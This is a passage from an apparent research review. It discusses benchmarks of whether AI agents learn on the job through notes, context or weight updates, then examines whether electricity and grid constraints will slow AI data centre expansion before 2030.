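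| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | $8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 12.0 | $27 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | 8.1 | $13 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | $15 |

On average, every system improved with experience, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context beats dedicated memory systems, but this isn't true of every pairing of model and memory system. Full context did beat ACE, which cost the most and gained little, and the notepads with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 and full context gained the same amount within the margin of error, and Mem0 is ahead on the leaderboard. With Gemini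 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than full context. The gain for GPT-5.4's notepad doubled between the paper and the leaderboard, so small differences deserve little weight.

The leaderboard still lists the same twelve systems, although Snorkel AI already ranks Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on other benchmarks. It also has no human score for comparison yet, though Snorkel AI is helping to establish one for some of the series.

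Most of the learning occurred in radio monitoring, database questions and sales forecasts, where accumulated facts or data help a great deal. GPT-5.4 with full context raised its radio total from 19.8 to 46.2 out of 90. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad raised its sales total from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12.

In poker, where a player must turn observations into a strategy, the same notepad hurt Sonnet's results. Over 120 hands, the model won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with its notes.

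The medical studies were harder still. In one of them, an agent had seen relevant variables in earlier studies but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema". It gave all 28 the same estimate and scored almost nothing. In the sales series, an agent flattened its forecast for a bed frame because it thought its previous forecast had been too high. After the next result, it predicted growth of about 16 per cent a year. Both agents had useful experience but drew the wrong lesson from it or none.

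Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first item after a change of conditions from the gain on later items. For GPT-5.4 with full context, almost none of the gain came on those first items, so the model was mainly adapting to the current conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most learning from one set of conditions to the next, though it adapted more slowly to new information. This is some evidence in favor of notes that doesn't show up in the overall ranking.

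### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models get better with practice at a little-known wilderness game played almost entirely with cards. A model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times, each of which would take an experienced person two to four hours. It can explore freely in the first eight playthroughs, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. For most models, the context is compacted into a summary when it reaches 250,000 tokens. The model's weights stay the same, so it can learn only through these summaries and its own notes.

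At the launch in July 2026, scores stayed roughly flat no matter how many times the models played. Epoch AI then measured learning more directly by comparing models given ten playthroughs with the same models given only two and told to score as high as possible right away. At first, the models did no better with ten playthroughs than with two, and some did worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models achieved two or three more. This is the best evidence so far that a leading model can improve through practice while its weights stay fixed.

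A high score in the game doesn't by itself show learning. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. Astra did so partly by exploiting a card that lets players avoid much of the planning around travel and fatigue, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning more broadly, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it. The people played before the ban, so comparing their scores with newer models' scores isn't quite fair.

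Increasing the number of playthroughs to 18 made little further difference, and Epoch AI stopped doing these longer runs in September. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. Poor notes may partly explain why the models stopped improving. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to see whether models do this unprompted. Better note-taking software might therefore produce more learning than the benchmark shows.

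Epoch AI also used the game for a rare test of whether more context helps. It compared summarising the context at 250,000 tokens with letting it fill about 90 per cent of the window. With the shorter context, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher, and two other models did slightly better. But Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points higher with the longer context. A longer record of their own play therefore did not help most of these models, contrary to what supporters of long contexts would expect. The result for Fable 5 suggests that this depends on the model and may change.

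### Notes that help one task and harm another

In the poker series, the model did worse with notes than without them. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way this can happen. An agent repairing code writes down an instruction that worked, then later applies it to a different kind of problem, where the instruction does harm. The paper's system tests each new instruction by running code before accepting it, then files it under one family of tasks and retrieves it only for that family.

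In tests with Qwen3-Coder-Next on 27 randomly ordered series of code repairs, keeping separate notes for each family of tasks raised average performance by 0.063 over shared notes and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. Shared notes were slightly worse than never updating the memory. This is good evidence that organizing notes better can make useless ones useful without changing the model's weights. The method depends on knowing which family a new task belongs to, which is easier for code repairs than for an office worker's tasks.

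*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests separately for the benefits and harms of memory. Claude Code works through a project's past problems while a memory system takes notes. The researchers then freeze the notes and give the agent 133 problems that it usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved. A memory system that helps with the first group but causes failures in the second hasn't clearly improved the agent.

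Combining lessons from different tasks is harder than reusing a single lesson. Shu and colleagues designed AgentCL (2026) to test both memory and this ability to combine lessons, using controlled series of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). The medical studies in Continual Learning Bench require a similar combination, since no single dataset contains all the relevant variables. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* tests agents on machine-learning research, where they form hypotheses, run code and select a solution. It measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and how good its final result is.

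### Which tasks needed new weights

All the systems in the experiments above kept their weights fixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, most of them on Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. GEPA and ACE rewrite the model's instructions or playbook. Four methods train all the weights, two by ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and two by some form of self-distillation. Of the remaining two, one compresses context into a small trained component and the other makes temporary changes to a few weights.

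The clearest evidence for training all the weights came from teaching the model unrelated skills in succession. It learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. GEPA improved its finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only one method, a version of self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

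Results were more mixed when the model had to learn 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without losing facts that hadn't. GEPA learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distillation method that had done best on separate skills did worse here, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning was the only kind of weight training that learned changes without a comparable loss elsewhere. However, none of the eight methods kept a searchable store of dated facts, which is the obvious remedy, so the experiment doesn't show that facts need to go into the weights.

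In the test of slow trends, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Distillation reached about 62 per cent accuracy on later years, while GEPA, ACE and reinforcement learning became less accurate on them. This suggests that weak patterns spread over thousands of documents are hard to put into written instructions. But distillation stayed at about 50 per cent on past years, no better than guessing, so the result for later years needs repeating on other data.

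An agent could improve at chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message, without new weights. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight model on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on chains of the same length from zero to 40 per cent. But it used successful attempts by a stronger model, so Qwen3-8B was learning from that model's experience, not its own. On ten-step chains, every version still failed nearly every time.

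*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient for most kinds of change. This is too broad for current systems, because the experiments used a small model with its reasoning mode off, which writes and applies notes much less well than a leading model. The most persuasive result is for unrelated skills, where GEPA learned each skill but then lost it. Even so, separate instructions for each skill, like the separate notes Cheng and colleagues used, might have prevented much of that loss.

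### An experiment that would decide

These tests are far shorter than the months of work that Amodei's claim is about. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker, and most have fewer than 50 items. This favours keeping the full history in context, because a short history is less likely to outgrow the window or fill up with outdated material.

The tasks are also easier to describe in words than many jobs. A board game has a rulebook, and a player can write down a good strategy for it. The progress of models at Earthborne Rangers therefore supports the case for notes, but it doesn't show that notes can teach the skills in Patel's examples of the saxophone student and the biologist who recognises a macrophage. Patel's side of the argument also lacks evidence from these tasks, because Asawa and colleagues haven't yet tested any method that updates weights.

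A decisive experiment would give four copies of the same leading model the same real job for several months. One would keep everything in its context, one would use notes and search, one would update its weights, and one would start afresh every day. All four would have the same amount of computation, including any used for training or searching notes. Researchers would measure every month how much each copy had improved on new work, check that it hadn't lost unrelated abilities, and compare it with people new to the job.

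*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets stricter conditions for such a test. Nobody may tell the system which task it is doing or when the task changes, nothing may undo the consequences of its earlier actions, and it must learn throughout. The first condition seems unnecessary for most jobs, since a manager normally tells a newcomer when a project changes. The other two are reasonable, because an employee can't start the month again after a mistake.

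If the copy with notes improved as fast as both the new employees and the copy that updated its weights, there would be little reason to update weights for that job. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the weight-updating copy kept improving and retained its other abilities, Patel would be right about that job. The test would need to cover more than one job, because the result could easily differ between a lawyer, who works mostly from documents, and a video editor.

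## The case that electricity supply will slow AI before 2030

A model that learned on the job for months would need electricity throughout, whether it kept its experience in notes, a long context or its weights. AI companies are building data centres for this kind of work, and many people who plan or insure power projects expect the grid to hold these companies back. A data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian article on the International Energy Agency's latest forecasts. On this view, companies will have chips and buildings ready before 2030 but will have to wait for the power to run them.

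In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, who calls this a "mismatch in timing". Before a utility adds a large customer, he says, it has to make sure that thousands of connected parts will still work together. American utilities are also out of practice at building, because they built more capacity than they needed in the 1980s and 1990s and demand then grew little for about 25 years. Gramlich attributes about half of today's growth in demand to data centres and the rest to electric vehicles, electric heating and new factories.

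Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, says companies typically ask for power within two years. A gigawatt, enough for about 750,000 American homes, can take much longer to provide. She expects 50 to 60 per cent of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for.

Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that power to American data centres has risen by an average of 19 per cent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2 per cent a year. Because data centres took about 5 per cent of US grid capacity in 2025, growth of 19 per cent adds a load equal to about 1 per cent of the grid, half of what the grid adds in a year. If other new uses add as much load as data centres, as Gramlich estimates, the two together already take nearly all the new capacity. If both of Howden's rates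 continued, data centres would reach almost 11 per cent of capacity in 2030, and their growth alone would then take all the capacity the grid adds.

The squeeze is therefore real, but much milder than a tenfold difference in growth suggests. Howden also calculates that to keep their share of the grid's power at 5 per cent through 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58 per cent of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid. Howden considers that unlikely, but the share does not have to stay at 5 per cent.

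### Two projections for 2030

The two best-known projections of worldwide use are from the IEA and Gartner, a market research firm. The November figure in the table is from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Gartner's figures are from Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026).

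| Projection | Use in 2025 | Use in 2030 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA, November 2026 | – | 1,000 TWh | about 16% from the April figure for 2025 |
| Gartner, 2026 | 447 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | at least 22% |

Gartner's forecast starts lower than the IEA's and ends higher. The starting points differ because companies disclose little about their electricity use, so both have to estimate it. The IEA bases its estimate mainly on worldwide server sales and uses satellite images to check the construction of large sites, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian report on the outlook.

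AI accounts for most of the gap between the Gartner and IEA forecasts for 2030. Gartner expects conventional servers to use about 200 TWh in 2027, hardly more than in 2025. It expects electricity use by AI-optimised servers to grow about sixfold, from 95 TWh in 2025 to nearly 600 TWh in 2030, close to half of its forecast total. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple. The IEA counts whole sites and Gartner counts servers wherever they are, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain why Gartner's growth factor is twice the IEA's.

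Gartner's total of 565 TWh for 2026 consists of 175 TWh for AI-optimised servers, about 195 TWh for conventional servers and 195 TWh for cooling. Cooling uses more than half a watt-hour for every watt-hour of computing, a PUE of about 1.5. If the new AI sites use much less electricity for cooling than that, Gartner's total for 2030 is probably too high.

Both projections allow for parts shortages and project delays. The IEA says bottlenecks make faster growth less likely before 2030, and that electricity use could exceed its expectations afterwards. Gartner warns that grids won't be able to meet demand once consumption passes 1,200 TWh, so its figure may be closer to data centres' demand than to their actual consumption.

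Capacity figures are harder to interpret. According to the November outlook, as reported by Portfolio, the world's data centres have 120 gigawatts of capacity today and are expected to add another 120 by 2030, more than three-quarters of it for AI-optimised servers. At full power all year, data centres with 240 gigawatts of capacity would use about 2,100 TWh, twice what the IEA expects. The gap is partly because operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. Planned capacity therefore overstates the energy the sites will use, though a utility must still be able to deliver the power it has promised.

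Forecasts for the United States are proportionally higher. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) forecasts that capacity there will grow from 62 gigawatts in March 2026 to 152 by 2030. This 90-gigawatt increase would be three-quarters of the growth the IEA expects worldwide, so the two forecasts are unlikely both to be right unless they count capacity differently. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres could use nearly 12 per cent of US electricity, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018. Arshad gives the date for this as 2028, Osmonbekov as 2030.

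### From a connection request to full power

Suppose a developer in the United States wants to build a one-gigawatt data centre and asks for a grid connection in January 2027. The request states how much power the site will need, where and by when. Engineers at the utility or grid operator then add the site to a computer model of the network and check whether any line or transformer would overload, for example on the hottest afternoon of the year with another line out of service. If so, they list the equipment and lines the network needs and their cost.

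The utility normally asks for money before it orders equipment. Burke says utilities now ask developers for more because they don't want to be "stranded" with the cost of equipment for a data centre that never opens. Portfolio reports that developers in many regions still wait years for a connection, even though several governments have changed their rules to favour credible requests, flexible customers and developers who bring their own power.

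After the study, the project may have to wait for some or all of the following.

| What the project needs | Time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 2–3 years |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years, up to 5 for the largest (formerly 6–12 months) |
| A new high-voltage line or substation | roughly 4–6 years |
| A new US power plant, from its own connection request to operation | 5 years (median for plants that opened in 2025) |
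| A wider expansion of the grid | 10–15 years |

The power plant figure comes from Berkeley Lab's research, which Osmonbekov cites, and the others come from Panorama. The five years include permits, financing and construction as well as the wait for a grid connection. They apply to generators, so they don't measure how long a data centre waits for its own connection. They matter to a data centre when its region has no spare generating capacity.

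If the nearest substation has room and the utility orders transformers after six months of study, the transformers could arrive between mid-2029 and mid-2031. The building would be finished in 2029 or 2030. If the site needs a new line, it probably won't get full power before 2031. Some lines take much longer. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* says renewable power plants take one to five years and transmission can take three to five times as long.

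These lead times are the strongest evidence for the argument. A project that needs a new power line and hasn't yet applied for a connection is unlikely to run at full power before 2030, even if its owner has plenty of money. Most of the large grid-connected sites that will open by then must already be in a queue or under construction.

New power plants also face delays. Orders for gas turbines, which burn gas to drive a generator, rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. Portfolio reports that waiting times and prices for turbines and transformers are still rising.

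But a data centre whose power line is late can often start with the power that is available, because operators install servers in stages. Gramlich says utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably, so he thinks long waits are a more immediate consequence than widespread blackouts. Some data centres may accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. Such a connection would suit training, which can pause and resume from a saved copy of the weights, better than a chatbot that people expect to answer at once.

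Experts disagree somewhat about what is scarce. S&P Global says the main obstacle is a lack of lines and substations rather than power plants. It also calculates that, if nothing held data centres back, the United States could run short of generation by 2028, and that PJM and ERCOT, the grid operators for much of the eastern United States and most of Texas, could come under pressure sooner. Both can be true, because building more lines would let more data centres connect and bring the shortage of generation closer.

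### A small share of the world's electricity

World electricity use was 28,200 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. By the IEA's April figures, data centres' share would rise from 1.7 per cent to 2.8 per cent. They would account for less than a tenth of the growth, with the rest coming from industry, transport, air conditioning and other uses. China is expected to add about 2,600 TWh, more than five times the increase from data centres worldwide.

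The strain on supply is greater in the places where companies build data centres. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) attributes about half of the growth in US demand this decade to data centres. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, the capacity of planned data centres far exceeds the peak demand that the local grid can currently support. In *The Energy and AI Nexus*, a presentation in May, Siddharth Singh (2026) compared data centres with factories, steel plants and mines and pointed out that data centres cluster together, which makes them difficult for local grids to supply.

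A region may have to connect dozens of new data centres within a few years, which rarely happens with steel plants, though they also use a great deal of power. Data centres that apply in the same area may all need the same substation or line. It may have room for the first two, while the third may require an upgrade that takes five years. Spare electricity elsewhere in the country doesn't help unless the lines in between have room to carry it.

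Grid operators also have to plan for peak demand. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, projected in 2025 that summer peak demand would grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years. That was 69 per cent more growth than it had projected a year earlier, and the increase was mainly due to data centres. In the western part of the grid, planned data centres make up 10 per cent of forecast demand on average but as much as 40 per cent in some areas. In those areas, an error in a single data-centre forecast could be larger than a year's ordinary growth in demand.

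S&P Global estimates that two-thirds of newly planned US data-centre capacity is outside crowded areas such as Northern Virginia. Training is the easiest work to move, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Moving relieves the most congested grids, but a cluster of new sites may eventually congest the grid in the new area too.

### Loads that change within a second

Generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz (cycles a second). If demand drops, the frequency rises. Generators and other equipment disconnect to prevent damage when the frequency moves too far from normal.

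The IEA says AI data centres repeatedly change their load by more than 50 per cent of their rated capacity within a second. In training, thousands of chips work on the same step, then exchange their results before starting the next one. They draw much more power while calculating than while waiting for data, and because they do this together, the swings add up. In a conventional data centre, which runs many unrelated programs, the swings largely cancel out.

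Before any control system reacts, the frequency changes at about this rate:

change per second = ΔP · f / (2 · H · S)

ΔP is the sudden gap between demand and supply, f is the normal frequency and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose a one-gigawatt site suddenly draws an extra 0.5 gigawatts from a grid with 50 gigawatts of generators, f is 60 hertz and H is 4 seconds. The frequency starts to fall by 0.075 hertz a second, which a grid of this size can normally correct. If the same site depended on its own 2 gigawatts of generators, the frequency would start to fall by almost 1.9 hertz a second, and the equipment would have very little time to respond.

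This calculation is simplified, but it shows why the swings affect a small network far more than a large one. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the swings can stretch the technical limits of on-site gas plants. On a large grid, they mainly cause problems near the site, where they can make the voltage fluctuate, or when several sites change their load together. Batteries can respond fast enough to smooth the swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. The swings therefore add cost and equipment to a project, but they are unlikely to stop many projects by themselves.

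### Opposition where data centres are built

Data centre projects also need permission, which has become harder to get in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, opposition over power and water costs helped block more than 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first months of 2026. That is equal to almost a quarter of the $565 billion that the IEA says the world invested in data centres in 2025. On 3 November, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. In a survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 per cent of adults, and 70 per cent of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

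Many people are worried about their electricity bills. Arshad describes a study in *Nature Energy* in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17 per cent around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50 per cent of a household's bill, so a 20 per cent rise would add 6 to 10 per cent to the bill if the supplier passed all of it on. Feng and You also found that in the four grids they studied, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

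The IEA's November outlook, in contrast, finds no clear relationship yet between growth in data centre capacity and electricity prices. Both findings can be correct, because a strong effect in one congested area can disappear in a comparison of whole states or countries. The IEA adds that a data centre can even lower other customers' bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the fixed costs. A local council voting on a project will probably pay more attention to nearby prices than to an international average.

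A rejected project may still go ahead in another county, so not all of the $130 billion is lost. But the developer then has to submit a new connection request and restart the studies, which can add years.

### Speculative projects and other shortages

A queue of connection requests is poor evidence of how much power data centres need. An application costs little compared with a data centre, and a developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver power first has reason to apply to several for the same project. The IEA says in its November outlook that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". The new rules that favour credible requests should remove some of these duplicates, which would shorten the queue even if no new power lines were built.

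Construction is better evidence, and the IEA tracks it by satellite at 93 large AI sites. Capacity at these sites grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. The remaining 33 gigawatts are a little over a third of the 90 gigawatts or more that the IEA expects AI-optimised servers to add by 2030. The rest has to come from smaller sites and from projects at an earlier stage, which long lead times for power lines and transformers can still delay the most.

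The tenfold growth is also evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that power has already stopped the expansion. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, when the industry was already complaining about the grid. Panorama reports that finished data centres have no power while they wait for a grid connection, but it doesn't name any or give their capacity. A count of completed buildings without power, with the date each was ready, would be much stronger evidence than any of the queue figures.

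Power may not be the reason a project is late. The IEA lists advanced chip packaging and memory chips alongside power equipment as bottlenecks, and it expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. A company that can't get chips gains little from an earlier power connection. The memory shortage also suggests that power isn't the only limit, because if it were, chip makers would have trouble selling everything they make. Power could become the tighter limit once chip supplies improve, around the time S&P Global thinks generation in the United States could run short.

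A lack of financing can also delay data centre projects, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish this from a delay caused by waiting for a transformer. The IEA says data centre investment has become too large for companies to pay for from their own funds, so construction now depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn. Asianet Newsable notes that a fund of companies that rent out AI computing had lost over 43 per cent of its value in 2026 by the time the outlook came out, though several funds for electrical equipment had gained.

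The size of the effect depends on how long the delays last. Suppose developers plan to add 30 gigawatts a year for four years, to reach 240 gigawatts in 2030, and half of each year's projects are late, in line with Burke's estimate. A one-year delay would leave the world 15 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent, short of the plan at the end of 2030. A three-year delay, caused by the need for new lines, would leave it 45 gigawatts, or 19 per cent, short. If the late projects were a typical mix, more than three-quarters of the missing capacity would have been for AI-optimised servers. A company whose largest site was late could lose far more than the average.

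## The case that enough power can be built or bought in time

A company that can afford the chips for a large AI data centre can usually afford to pay well above the normal price for the electricity to run them. Researchers at Epoch AI therefore expect power to make data centres more expensive and delay some of them, but not to cap their growth. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks the United States will "probably" produce enough electricity to keep up. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts instead from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more tightly than chips or data do.

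The two sides disagree on whether spending money can bring power to a site sooner than the utility can build a new line, even if they accept the same figures for what electricity costs.

### Electricity as a share of the cost

At $60 a megawatt-hour, the 8.76 terawatt-hours that a one-gigawatt site uses in a year at full power cost about $0.53 billion.

Building and equipping the site costs far more than powering it. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, such as buildings, cooling and land. To get yearly costs, Epoch AI multiplies the hardware cost by 0.24 and the facilities cost by 0.13, factors that cover the limited life of the equipment and the return investors expect. The capital then costs roughly 0.24 × 30 + 0.13 × 14 = $9.0 billion a year, about 17 times as much as the electricity.

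Epoch AI's more recent cost model gives a slightly lower figure of $8.5 billion a year, including operating costs. In this model, the servers run at 71 per cent of capacity on average, the PUE is 1.14 and electricity costs $83.40 a megawatt-hour. The site uses 7.09 terawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.59 billion, or 7 per cent of the total. The next table changes only the price of electricity.

| Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Change in total |
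|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.43 billion | $8.3 billion | −2% |
| $83 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | – |
| $167 | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | +7% |
| $334 | $2.37 billion | $10.3 billion | +21% |

How long the chips last affects the owner's costs more than the price of power does. Epoch AI calculates that the total cost would be about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years and $7 billion a year if it lasted seven.

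Waiting for power is expensive too. A finished one-gigawatt site full of chips but without power would still cost its owner about $7.9 billion a year. Paying ten times the normal electricity price for that year would add only $5.3 billion. A company can often send the chips to another site or buy them later, so it loses less than this by waiting, but it still has good reason to pay more for power that comes early.

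This calculation shows how much companies would be willing to pay for power, but not whether anyone can supply it. A utility that needs five years to build a line can't build it in one year even if a customer offers ten times the price, and when turbines are scarce, a high bid may only move one buyer ahead of another. The argument therefore depends on ways of getting power that avoid new lines or make better use of existing ones.

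Texas offers some evidence that supply can respond to prices. The magazine Works in Progress reports that peak solar output on the state's main grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025. Over about the same period, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 to 39 per cent of the price in the most expensive hour. Developers had added a lot of electricity at midday, but a data centre also needs it at night.

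### Gas turbines at the data centre

A data centre with its own gas turbines can start running before a power line reaches it, if it has a pipeline and the permits. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, used turbines to open Colossus 1, a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. Others had told the company it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. OpenAI's much larger site in Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on power from its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

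A site that relies on its own turbines has to buy extra ones, because some will be out of service for repairs and the rest have to cope with sudden changes in the load. On a large grid, hundreds of power plants back each other up. The IEA calculates that on-site gas needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the demand it serves, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators.

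The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If these figures are for installed capacity, the generators could reliably serve about 9 to 21 gigawatts of load. That is at most a little over a sixth of the 120 gigawatts the IEA expects the world's data centres to add by then. On-site gas could therefore let many important sites open sooner, but most new capacity would still need the grid.

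Developers' plans for off-grid power have grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, no AI data centre planned in October 2025 involved more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the largest proposals were for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power. But the IEA found from satellite images that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about one-fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks.

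The strongest objection to on-site generation is the shortage of turbines. A data centre's turbines come from the same factories as those for ordinary power plants, and the extra 30 to 70 per cent makes the shortage worse. The IEA doubts that generating power on site is necessarily faster when many companies try it at once. xAI opened a 140-megawatt site in 122 days, but one buyer's speed at that scale is weak evidence of how fast a hundred gigawatts could be built.

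Fuel is less of a problem. In *The Rise of AI*, the National Center for Energy Analytics expects the growth in gas-fired power to require 10 to 20 per cent more American gas production, and new export terminals to require about as much again. It considers this technically possible and thinks the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

Burning more gas also causes pollution. Ostrovsky describes an analysis for *TIME* in which University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after the turbines arrived. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. The IEA expects emissions from data centres worldwide to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 per cent of the electricity sector's total. A developer can reduce the local harm by installing pollution controls and building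 away from homes, though both can take time. These measures don't remove the carbon dioxide, and a government with strict climate targets could reasonably refuse a permit because of it.

### Batteries and contracts for solar power

Smoothing the rapid swings in an AI data centre's load takes little stored energy. Supplying an extra half a gigawatt for one second takes 139 kilowatt-hours, about what five American homes use in a day. Batteries to carry a one-gigawatt site through four hours of peak demand would have to hold 4 gigawatt-hours, nearly 29,000 times as much.

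Both uses help a site get connected, but batteries only store electricity that a power plant has produced. Ostrovsky points out that they run out after a few hours, which limits how well they can fill the gaps in solar power. Companies are trying to make them run for longer. The IEA reports that one data centre operator has signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record.

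A contract for clean electricity doesn't always bring power to the data centre either. Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate purchase agreements for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. Microsoft's planned 250 megawatts of solar panels, for example, are meant only to match the electricity that its data centre in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, gets from gas. Such contracts can help the grid as a whole by paying for new power plants, but they don't shorten the wait for a power line to the site.

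### Using less power at peak hours

Utilities build for peak demand, which leaves much of the grid with spare capacity at other times. With a flexible connection, a data centre agrees to draw less power at the peak and can connect before the utility builds anything new.

In a 2025 study that Epoch AI cites, Norris and colleagues estimated that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if data centres gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly electricity use. That equals shutting down completely for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44.

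Epoch AI's figure for a one-gigawatt site is $8.5 billion a year, so 0.25 per cent of the computing is worth about $21 million. Epoch AI also describes a more demanding arrangement, in which a site cuts its load significantly for 1 to 5 per cent of the time. Even a complete shutdown for 5 per cent of the year would waste $425 million, much less than would be lost by waiting a year.

Ostrovsky says there are significant technical problems to solve before all data centres can do this. The hours of highest demand tend to cluster in heatwaves and cold spells, when chatbot users still expect answers. Diesel generators could cover some of the gap, but a gigawatt of them might emit 100 tons of pollutants within a few hours, and American law imposes major permitting requirements on a site that emits more than that in a year. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, so the line to a particular site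 may not have room. The figure is best read as an estimate of what the grid could accept if utilities, regulators and data centres all changed how they work. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to developers who agree to reduce their load.

Using spare capacity can also help keep household bills down. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that growth in demand was associated with lower average retail prices at the state level. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of the electricity, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

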